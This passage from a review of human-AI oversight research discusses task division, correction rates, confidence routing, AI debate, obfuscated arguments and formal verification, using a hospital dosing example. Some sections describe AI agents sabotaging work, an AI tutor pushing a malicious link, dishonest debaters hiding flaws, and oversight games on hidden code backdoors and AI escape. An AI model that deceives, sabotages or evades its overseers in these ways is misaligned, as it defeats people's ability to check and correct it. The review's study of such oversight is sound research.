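All of this is theory. Siddique chose the values as plausible illustrations, and no experiment has measured them in safety engineering. A single assumption does most of the damage: if engineers spend only 30% of their effort looking for new hazards, the share they find drops from 89% to 72%. By Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself before reviewing its draft became as good as working without it. (The paper gives 74%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

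Siddique compares this with having people and the AI work separately and somebody merge their lists, which finds 88%. But that figure assumes three people, while the 68% assumes one. With three reviewers, the first formula gives 73%, which narrows the gap to 15 percentage points. If a single engineer writes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing, Siddique's assumptions give 90%.

There is some evidence that AI can make professionals worse at their jobs. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That is a large effect on skilled people, but the experiment doesn't show that the four causes in the theory were responsible.

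The same narrowing could happen when people put the results together themselves, even without a finished draft. A doctor who receives a table with columns for bleeds, clots and deaths will probably think about those outcomes and not about any patients the trials left out.

### When people do add value

People are most likely to help if they are better than the AI at the step they perform. An AI might extract trial results more accurately than a doctor and still be worse at judging whether those results apply to frail patients. In that case, the doctor should do only the judging. Vaccaro and colleagues think that many of the decision experiments might have gone better if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly superior. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) also includes dividing up roles among its design principles.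 This is the best support for the proposal in the research on human-AI teams, but it is more a recommendation than a finding. Dividing the work this way also requires the hospital to compare the doctor with the AI again whenever a better model comes out.

It also helps if the person knows something the AI doesn't. The radiologists had the clinical history, and the fact-checkers had web search. A doctor may know why the hospital raised the dosing question and what kind of patients it treats. Confining the AI to subtasks protects this advantage, because the AI never sees the rest of the file, and should make the doctor's errors overlap less with the AI's. But some of the advantage is then artificial, because an AI with the whole file might have used the same information just as well. In that case, the hospital would be giving up accuracy to keep the doctor's contribution distinct.

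People can also add value on the cases where an AI is unsure, if its stated confidence is reliable. Average performance can hide the cases where people add value. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents a method for finding cases in which human judgement adds to an algorithm's prediction, and tests it on chest X-rays, where the algorithms were about as good as expert radiologists overall. This sorting requires many similar cases with known answers. A hospital could do it for hundreds of numbers extracted from trial reports, but not for the decision about the dose, which it makes only once.

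Knowing one's own limits also seems to matter. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Daniel Martin (2026) analysed the data on the same 227 radiologists and found that less accurate ones tended to gain more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also gained more. Each standard deviation of closer match went with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, which is small, but the average gain from AI in this analysis was also only half a point. These are correlations, and the one for confidence was unclear in some parts of the data.

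Finally, including a person can be worthwhile even if average accuracy falls. Suppose an AI working alone makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and one of them would kill a patient. A doctor who catches that one but adds 20 trivial mistakes has made the hospital safer despite lowering average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medical diagnosis and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. Many of the experiments they pooled used a single measure of overall accuracy, which counts a fatal mistake the same as a trivial one.

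## Does dividing the task help people catch AI errors?

Dividing a task might make AI errors easier to catch, but in most experiments on human-AI teams, people judge a finished AI answer. Two experiments from 2026 come closest to testing this. In one, dividing the task made almost no difference to how often the final answer was right when the AI alone would have been wrong. In the other, people who worked through a divided task corrected far fewer of the AI's errors than people who worked without AI. But in both experiments the AI split the task and combined the results, so neither directly tests the proposal.

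### When the pieces leave out the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu and colleagues, reports the earlier experiment, in which an AI split a case of stolen funds into 14 harmless questions. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, split each test item into about nine subtasks. People had to answer the subtasks on which its stated confidence was below 80%, which were about a fifth of the total.

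Xu and colleagues tried this only on the items where the model was least confident, since people should be most useful there. The table shows how many of the 122 test items each arrangement got right. "People alone" is the majority answer of several people who saw the whole question.

| Kind of question | Items | People alone | AI alone | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several look-ups | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
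| Reading comprehension on long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Extremely hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Dividing the task worked best on the look-up questions. A typical question asked for a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events, and a person can search for each fact separately. People answered nearly half of these subtasks. They could also search the web, while the AI working alone had to rely on memory.

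People contributed almost nothing to the larger gain on reading comprehension, which was 25 percentage points over people working alone. They answered only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the AI did just as well without dividing the task.

On the science questions, dividing the task produced one correct answer out of 12. These questions required expert knowledge that the participants didn't have, and each answer had to satisfy several constraints at once. On some, GPT-5-mini answered every piece with at least 90% confidence, sent nothing to a person and reached the wrong conclusion. The comparison probably slightly overstates the loss, because the right answer was always listed first and people tended to pick the first option.

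The worst results were on deception, where the task was to judge whether an AI's behaviour was suspicious, based on a conversation or a record of an AI agent at work. All 17 final answers were wrong, although the paper's introduction reports this as a gain of zero points. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split it into ten subtasks on gardening topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. Xu and colleagues explain that it divided up the conversation's subject matter and dropped the question of whether the tutor was deceiving anyone. The people who filled in the gaps had no subtask in which to raise that question.

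About a third of the transcripts in the three datasets contained no deception, so a model that always answered "no" would probably have been right a few times. The score of zero therefore suggests that many of the combined answers didn't address the question.

A hospital could make the same mistake. If it asked an AI whether a drug company's trial report was misleading, the AI might split the question into subtasks about doses, ages and bleeding rates. Each answer could be accurate, but nobody would have checked whether the company had left out an unfavourable result.

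In the experiment, dividing the task did not clearly help people correct the AI. On items the AI got wrong, people working alone were right 19.3% of the time and answers from the divided task were right 20.5% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. On items the AI got right, accuracy was 43.5% for people working alone and 35.8% for the divided task, which could also be chance.

These are small numbers from one model and 59 people without specialist training. Over the full test set of 952 items, the best way of combining human and AI answers beat the AI alone by 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, barely above the 5% false alarm rate of such tests. The total failure on deception is harder to attribute to chance, but it may be specific to how they told the model to split the items.

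The paper is also inconsistent about what participants saw. According to its description of the interface, they saw the AI's proposed answer to every subtask, including the ones they had to answer themselves, but according to its results section, they answered without seeing the AI's answers. Xu and colleagues use the second account to explain why they found no sign of overreliance in the divided task, so that explanation is unreliable.

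### Opportunity, risk and correction rate

Shi, Christ and colleagues ran a much larger experiment later, in July and August, and reported it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many items resembled real oversight work. For example, participants judged whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, or whether an AI's report to its manager was deceptive. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

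Shi and colleagues define two quantities that describe what a person could add to an AI. The opportunity $\Omega$ is the share of items that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. The risk $R$ is the share that the person gets wrong and the AI gets right:

$$\Omega = \Pr(\text{person right, AI wrong}) \qquad R = \Pr(\text{person wrong, AI right})$$

Let $B$ be the share that both get right. The person's accuracy is then $B + \Omega$ and the AI's is $B + R$. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would score $B + \Omega + R$. That is $\Omega$ more than the AI alone and $R$ more than the person alone, so the most that anyone can gain over the better of the two is

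$$\min(\Omega, R)$$

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI, the person and the AI were both right 49.8% of the time ($B$), only the person was right 12.7% of the time ($\Omega$), and only the AI was right 15.5% of the time ($R$). People without help therefore scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above Sonnet. The possible gain can't exceed the AI's error rate, so it must eventually shrink as models improve.

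The correction rate, or the share of the AI's errors on which the person is right, is the opportunity divided by the AI's error rate:

$$\text{correction rate} = \Pr(\text{person right} \mid \text{AI wrong}) = \frac{\Omega}{\Pr(\text{AI wrong})}$$

This measure is more useful than overall accuracy when a doctor's job is to stop a bad guideline, because a doctor who agrees with a correct AI adds nothing the hospital didn't already have.

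People could contribute a good deal on these tasks because their errors overlapped less with each model's errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and those of a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, would have given the right answer on 74.9% of the test items. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and people's would have given it on 79.1%, even though people were slightly less accurate than Gemini. A hospital that replaced the doctor's check with one by another AI could therefore lose some corrections, even if the second AI was more accurate than the doctor.

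### More right answers but fewer corrections

In one of the two kinds of assistance, which Shi and colleagues call iterative subtask delegation, Gemini stated the overall aim, split the item into subtasks and explained why each one mattered. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the others blank. It then either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

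With this help, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But their correction rate, measured on the items that Gemini alone got wrong, fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both can be true because Gemini was right more often than it was wrong. Scaled to 1,000 items, the number of right answers from people looks like this:

| | Gemini right (634 items) | Gemini wrong (366 items) | All 1,000 items |
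|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| People with the divided task | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With the task divided, people gained 72 right answers and lost 52. All of the gains were on items Gemini would have got right, and all of the losses were on items it would have got wrong. The highest accuracy possible from choosing between the person's answer and Gemini's on each item therefore fell from 76.6% to about 71%, even though people had become more accurate. A hospital that tested its doctors only on overall accuracy would conclude that dividing the task had helped them.

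For the household robot, people without help correctly rejected 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans. With the divided task, they rejected 84.9%, but their accuracy on safe plans rose. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements about the robot, so this comparison depends heavily on who they were.

On a set of questions about fairness, dividing the task raised people's accuracy on the test items from 38% to 72%. Gemini also scored 72% on its own, so a hospital in that position could have done as well by using Gemini alone.

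Accuracy on deception rose from about 61% to 72% on records of AI agents that might be sabotaging their work, and barely changed on a set of possibly deceptive messages. In the earlier experiment, it had collapsed. Tying every subtask to the overall aim may have kept the focus on possible deceit. That would fit the explanation Xu and colleagues gave for their result, although the models and most of the tasks had also changed.

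The correction rate probably fell in large part because the AI had already filled in so much. On questions about cultural knowledge, which made up nearly a third of all the items, Gemini had answered 96% of the subtasks in advance. In 86.5% of the sessions, the person had nothing left to answer, so they were mostly reviewing the AI's work even though the task was divided.

In one item from another dataset, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and people had to say which of two replies the user had preferred. All three people without help correctly chose the first. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had already filled in the second reply for both. In another subtask, Gemini noted that the replies shared most of their text, which might have counted against the second, but the final answers didn't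 take this into account. Splitting the question had only given Gemini several ways to state the same preference, and all three people who saw the subtasks chose the second reply.

Dividing the task can also create errors that the AI wouldn't have made alone. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini alone got it right. In the divided task, people saw only the subtasks. Three people started from different pre-filled facts, and each ended up with a different wrong director. One of them had seen the right name in the first round but rejected it in the second.

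The other kind of assistance showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers, with a short reason for each. It reduced the correction rate by about as much, from 36.7% to 20.6%. Pre-filled pieces therefore seem to have swayed people about as much as complete answers did. The two methods used different models, so the experiment can't show that one is safer than the other.

All of these comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran a separate study for each condition, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The fall in corrections is unlikely to be due to chance, because it also appears when they score each person separately and weight every dataset equally (10.8 points, 95% confidence interval 8.0 to 13.7). But the people who did the divided tasks may have differed from the others in ways that explain part of the fall.

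### Sending people the right questions

If people can correct only some AI errors, it would help to know in advance which items to send them. The usual method, confidence-based routing, sends people only the items the AI is unsure about. It gave the best results in the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o.

Routing worked much less well on these more varied tasks. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the best routing rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, while perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. The rule sent people only 9 of the 85 items that they got right and the AI got wrong. The AI's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%, too high for the rule to send them to people.

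On deception, the AI's confidence did not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If you picked one of each at random, the right answer would have the higher confidence only about half the time. Yet people had the most to add on deception, which made up a fifth of the test items but a third of those that only people got right.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment method and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI, whichever did better. One rule fitted to Gemini's answers always chose the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 available corrections. Another relied on whether the AI gave the same answer each time it was asked. It missed 39 dangerous robot tasks that people had correctly refused, because Sonnet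 had accepted them all five times.

The adjustments that made stated confidence more accurate on average didn't solve this. An AI that is right on 70% of its answers and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

*Enhancing AI Use* notes that people who choose what to delegate to an AI often delegate too little, or delegate the wrong tasks. In its experiments, showing people the AI's certainty before they chose didn't improve the combined results, and neither did showing them afterwards whether the AI had been right. People delegated more when they were shown both.

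Under the proposal, the doctor receives every piece, so the hospital doesn't need a routing rule. But a busy doctor will probably look hardest at the pieces the AI marks as uncertain, so the marks would have much the same effect as a routing rule. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split up the records of possible sabotage, it marked only 2.3% of the pieces as needing a person.

### The missing experiment

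No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people catch more AI errors when they combine the results themselves. Such a test would give some people the AI's results as separate pieces to combine and others the same results as a finished answer, then compare how often each group corrects the AI's errors.

The design used by Shi and colleagues may have come closer to the proposal than that of Xu and colleagues. They write that Gemini combined the answers and the person reviewed the result, but in some of their worked examples, people combine the answers. If people did this in many sessions, the low correction rate would be stronger evidence against the proposal, because combining the answers themselves would not have protected people from errors in the AI's pre-filled answers.

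Borrowing results from other kinds of team is also risky. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers, found five distinct types of team, and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. Their examples include a person and an AI controlling entry to a building, and two people and an AI taking aerial photographs.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) may be the closest thing to a direct test. In the experiment, 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator chose where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. One version of the AI system recommended up to three airports. Another only highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway or a crosswind that would be dangerous with a failed engine, and left the pilot to weigh them up. A third gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations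 in an emergency, and a fourth gave neither.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended nearby Hanover. This looked sensible, but Hanover could fill up with the many other planes diverted from Hamburg. No version of the system accounted for traffic, so the pilots had to think of it themselves, much as the doctor has to notice that kidney patients are missing from the trials.

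Zhang and colleagues found that highlights alone encouraged pilots to think further beyond the system's limits. In the Hamburg scenario, five of the pilots who got only recommendations and six of those who got both considered the few airports at the top of the list, compared with one of those who got only highlights. Pilots in all three groups also came up with their own options. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) offers a reason why recommendations might narrow people's thinking: checking a complete recommendation is an extra task outside the person's own reasoning, and it gets harder as the decision becomes more complex.

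This modestly supports giving people pieces and leaving the conclusion to them. But the groups were small, and the researchers had told the pilots that the system ignored anything not shown in its table. The system was also a hand-tuned scoring formula, which can't write a persuasive argument for Hanover. The scenarios tested whether pilots noticed a missing consideration, but not whether they would catch a false highlight, the equivalent of a wrong number in the doctor's table.

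Similar evidence from office work comes from a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues of how 244 consultants used GPT-4. According to Fortune (2026), consultants who kept control of the analysis and judged the AI's output for themselves avoided being misled by its confident mistakes. Others worked back and forth with the AI throughout, and some of them asked it to check its own work and were then convinced by its justification of a wrong answer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a related result in the earlier experiment where AI help cut consultants' accuracy by 19 points. Consultants who questioned the AI's suggestions, changed them or used only some of them did better than the rest. But the consultants chose how to work with the AI, so those who kept control may have been better at the task to begin with.

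## What would make human integration more reliable?

People correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when its help includes an answer. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the correction rate fell both when the AI suggested whole answers and when it filled in subtasks. The easiest change to try is therefore to remove the answer and keep the rest of the AI's help.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict.

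On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better. Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups that saw different parts of the AI's work, and compared the groups' accuracy on those 280 sentences. The table shows four of the groups.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
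|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | clearly worse than with no help |
| Two full AI analyses arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

The reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, even though several on-screen warnings said the material could be misleading. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference, so the useful part of the AI's work was probably finding the right passage.

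This comes close to the missing experiment on human integration, because it compared people who drew their own conclusion from the pieces with people who were given the same pieces and a conclusion. The result favours leaving the conclusion to people, but the pieces were a few quotations about one sentence, which are much easier to combine than four reports on a drug.

The evidence that showing verdicts does harm is firmer than the evidence that quotations help. The researchers tried nine kinds of help, and only the quotations clearly raised overall accuracy. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be perhaps a one in five chance of at least one differing that much from no help. By a later round, people from the same pool working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the AI's full analysis, shown with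 its confidence, made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as people get better at a task, but it may also be that the quotations never helped much.

Quotations worked best only on sentences where the AI was unsure. When it was confident, it was usually right, and some of the fuller displays worked better. The best overall result, 91.3%, came from letting the AI decide when it was confident and showing people the other sentences with quotations. When people judged those sentences unaided, the overall result was 89.3%. Some of that difference may come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

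Quotations are likely to be more useful than explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer. A list of a large model's numerical weights, for example, can accurately describe how the AI reached its answer without helping anyone check it. A page reference can be enough to check a bleeding rate, even if the AI got the number some other way. This suggests that every number in the hospital AI's table should link to its source passage in the trial report.

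But the AI still chooses the passages. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a report, but this check won't show that the next paragraph excludes patients with severe kidney disease. Quotations without context misled Ought's judges in the same way.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Relying on an AI too much is often a reasonable way to save effort, since checking takes time and the AI is usually right. In a review of earlier research, Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), among others, to note that requiring people to make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance. A doctor who has already written "8 mg for patients over 85" will notice when the AI's figures point to 6 mg and has a reason to find out why, while one who sees the AI's figures first may have nothing to compare them with. Siddique, in a theory of safety engineering,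 also favours making one's own list before asking the AI.

However, deciding first can make people stubborn. The fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o already trusted their own evidence too much, and writing down an answer first might have made that worse. Jain and colleagues cite research on a related design that leads people through a decision in visible steps. This design can reduce blind trust in AI, but it may also make people reject good advice. Deciding first also wouldn't stop people from treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence, as the radiologists did.

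The method also works only if the doctor can make a worthwhile judgement without the AI. A doctor can't guess the bleeding rates in six unread trials, but can decide in advance which patients to worry about and how many avoided bleeds would justify one extra stroke. Those decisions depend on the hospital's patients and values, and it is better to make them before seeing a persuasive table, which could sway the doctor toward a convenient answer.

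### Setting AI systems against each other

Sometimes the doctor can't judge the evidence even when all of it is on the screen. Another AI could then look for mistakes in the first AI's work, or two AI systems could argue while the doctor decides which is right.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Two systems take turns making short statements, and the judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle a question about passports, which is much easier than comparing every possible holiday.

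In theory, this lets a judge settle questions far beyond their own ability. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). The judge can only do simple arithmetic and check whether one number at a time is prime.

1. Alice also has to state how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives her count for the upper half.
2. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, says which.
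3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats.
4. After 40 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

The judge never looks at the other trillion numbers. If Alice's total is right, Bob can't win, because her counts are correct for whichever part he challenges.

If $H$ is the judge's verdict on a question $q$ after a series of statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on, Alice can win when

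$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means Alice has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge accepts her claim. A judge who can only check finished solutions can handle the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

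The judge may not have to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a problem, there is a debate that settles it in which the judge's number of looks at the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size would add only a fixed number of looks. This matters because human attention is usually the scarcest resource in oversight.

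Debate between AI agents depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where it holds. The judge also needs some facts that neither side can fake, such as the text of a trial report. In their small test, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

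Results with human judges have been less impressive. In 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had without it. That was encouraging, but the experiment involved only one AI and no debate. According to the review by Jain and colleagues, experiments in 2022 and 2023 found that debate helped people only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. They also cite a 2024 test of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

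The two opposing analyses in the fact-checking experiment were also a simple form of debate, with one turn for each side. They made no clear difference, but people may have ignored them because that version had twice as much text as the next longest. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. A better debate might help more, but the evidence that debate helps people is still limited compared with the theory.

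For the hospital, a system that argues against the lower dose would be most useful for finding omissions. Searching the trial reports for excluded patients would help it make its argument, but wouldn't help a system that only fills in a table. However, the rules must allow it to object that evidence is missing, and the rules of Ought's film-review experiment didn't allow that.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

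Debates between people also exposed a more basic problem, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that in debates about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that was certainly wrong, but nobody could find the mistake.

One example uses a 617-digit number from a test of encryption. Mathematicians can prove that the number isn't prime, but they can't find its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that the 617-digit number has no factor from 2 up to $X$, and none between $X$ and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. A judge could probably learn to recognise this trick. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments about the same questions were also long and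 complicated.

A judge who checks a few steps at random and finds no mistakes has much more reason to trust the conclusion if the argument can survive many small mistakes. Suppose a conclusion fails only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong. If it has failed, a judge who checks 20 steps has about an 88% chance of finding a mistake. But if one wrong step is enough to ruin the conclusion, the same 20 checks may have only a 2% chance of finding it, so they don't help much.

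*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) bases a new form of debate on this difference. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

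In the older version of debate, the honest debater lost if they couldn't locate the false step. In this version, the estimator can give low probabilities to several suspicious subclaims without knowing which one is false. If the flaw is hidden so well that even the prover can't find it, the prover can't show which probability is unreasonable, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

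The drawback is that some correct arguments lose as well. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose the case for the lower dose needs ten independent claims to hold. If each is 95% likely, the whole case is 60% likely, but if each is 90% likely, it is only 35% likely. Nobody can reliably tell whether a claim such as "the trial's patients resemble the hospital's" is 95% or 90% likely, so this argument is unstable. If any three of five independent trials are enough to support the lower dose, the same change lowers the probability of the conclusion only from 99.9% to 99.1%.

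Rejecting fragile arguments seems sensible for a guideline, where the alternative is usually to keep the current dose and wait. It would do more harm in an emergency. The theorem also assumes that the human's answers at the bottom of the debate are right, and nobody knows how many difficult real questions have a stable argument. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which illustrates how hard it can be to find the faulty step in a long argument. Three of the co-authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

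### When the AI outgrows its overseer

A check that works on today's model may fail on a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it watches. Language models played both roles in four games. The researchers scored them with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ in a game and its opponent has $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

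$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer whose rating in the game is 400 points lower would win about 9% of the time. But the gap in a particular game can be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability, which the researchers measured using ratings from a public chatbot ranking. The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability. The researchers assume a chain of oversight with the best number of steps, where each overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next overseer.

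| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two AI systems argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More hopefully, stronger judges did better in debates, while stronger debaters were no better at persuading judges. In the code game, greater ability helped saboteurs more than inspectors, mostly because stronger saboteurs wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to detect.

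These are rough estimates from simple games. The researchers also told the models to misbehave, which may differ from how a model would act on aims of its own. All the overseers were AI systems, so we can't use the results to calculate a doctor's success rate. But the trend is a problem for human integration, because a hospital can replace its model every few months but not its doctors. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for forms of oversight where the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from extra ability than the opponent does.

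### A program that checks whether the pieces fit

The overseer has a large advantage of this kind in mathematics, because a simple program can check a proof however clever its author was. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The new one has 43.1 million lines of Lean, the language Anthropic's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem.

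Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents started from a blueprint of the proof, and that Lean's kernel, its core checking program, verified every logical step. The kernel therefore made sure that the pieces fitted together, which is much of what a human integrator would do under this proposal.

The work also turned up things that people had missed, even though experts had been fitting these articles together by hand for decades. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy places where the agents had to depart from the published proofs, besides many minor errors such as typos and dropped hypotheses (conditions that a result needs but that somebody forgot to state).

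People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. If the definition of a simple group were wrong, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different theorem. But the statement and definitions are far shorter than 43.1 million lines, and a mathematician can check them without following the proof.

The same method works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with engineers at the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is a much stronger guarantee than testing them on a few thousand inputs would give. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the programs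 give the right answers.

So the human work moves to the specification, the precise statement of what the result must satisfy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells this kind of work, but their point doesn't depend on that. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is also optimistic about these methods, but warns that formally verified systems can have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to mean very different things.

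Writing a specification lets a person decide what the whole must satisfy before any finished result can influence them. Deciding before seeing the advice has the same advantage. The person can also ask colleagues to criticise the specification, which is much shorter than the work it describes.

The hospital could use a program to check part of its guideline. The dosing table needs 20 entries, one for each combination of five age groups and four levels of kidney function. The program can confirm that all 20 are there, that none exceeds the maximum dose, and that the dose never rises as kidney function falls. These checks would catch some mistakes that a tired doctor would miss, and a stronger model could not evade them more easily unless it could change the program.

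The decision itself is different because the case for a lower dose rests on measurements that might be wrong, whereas a theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians are free to choose. No proof can show that the trials recorded every bleed or that their patients resemble the hospital's. The hospital could write a rule that allows one extra stroke for a set number of avoided bleeds, but somebody has to choose that number first. If nobody thought to include kidney disease in the specification, a guideline that ignores it would pass every check.

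### Judging the result and judging where it came from

A result can be complete and correct even if nobody understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 conference to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video gives reviewers some evidence that a person understands a theorem, but it does little to establish that the theorem is true, which a proof checker can do better.

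Understanding a result matters when somebody has to use it in a new situation. A doctor who knows why the dose changed can tell whether the reason applies to an unusual patient, or whether a new trial undermines it. In mathematics, some of the people most involved in computer-checked proof also want more than a growing number of verified results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a badly planned rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

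When people can neither prove a result nor fully understand it, they can still ask how it was produced. In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. For example, a reader of a string theory textbook could check the equations or consider the training and reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more as the output gets harder to judge. For an AI, the process includes how its developer built it as well as the steps it took on a particular task.

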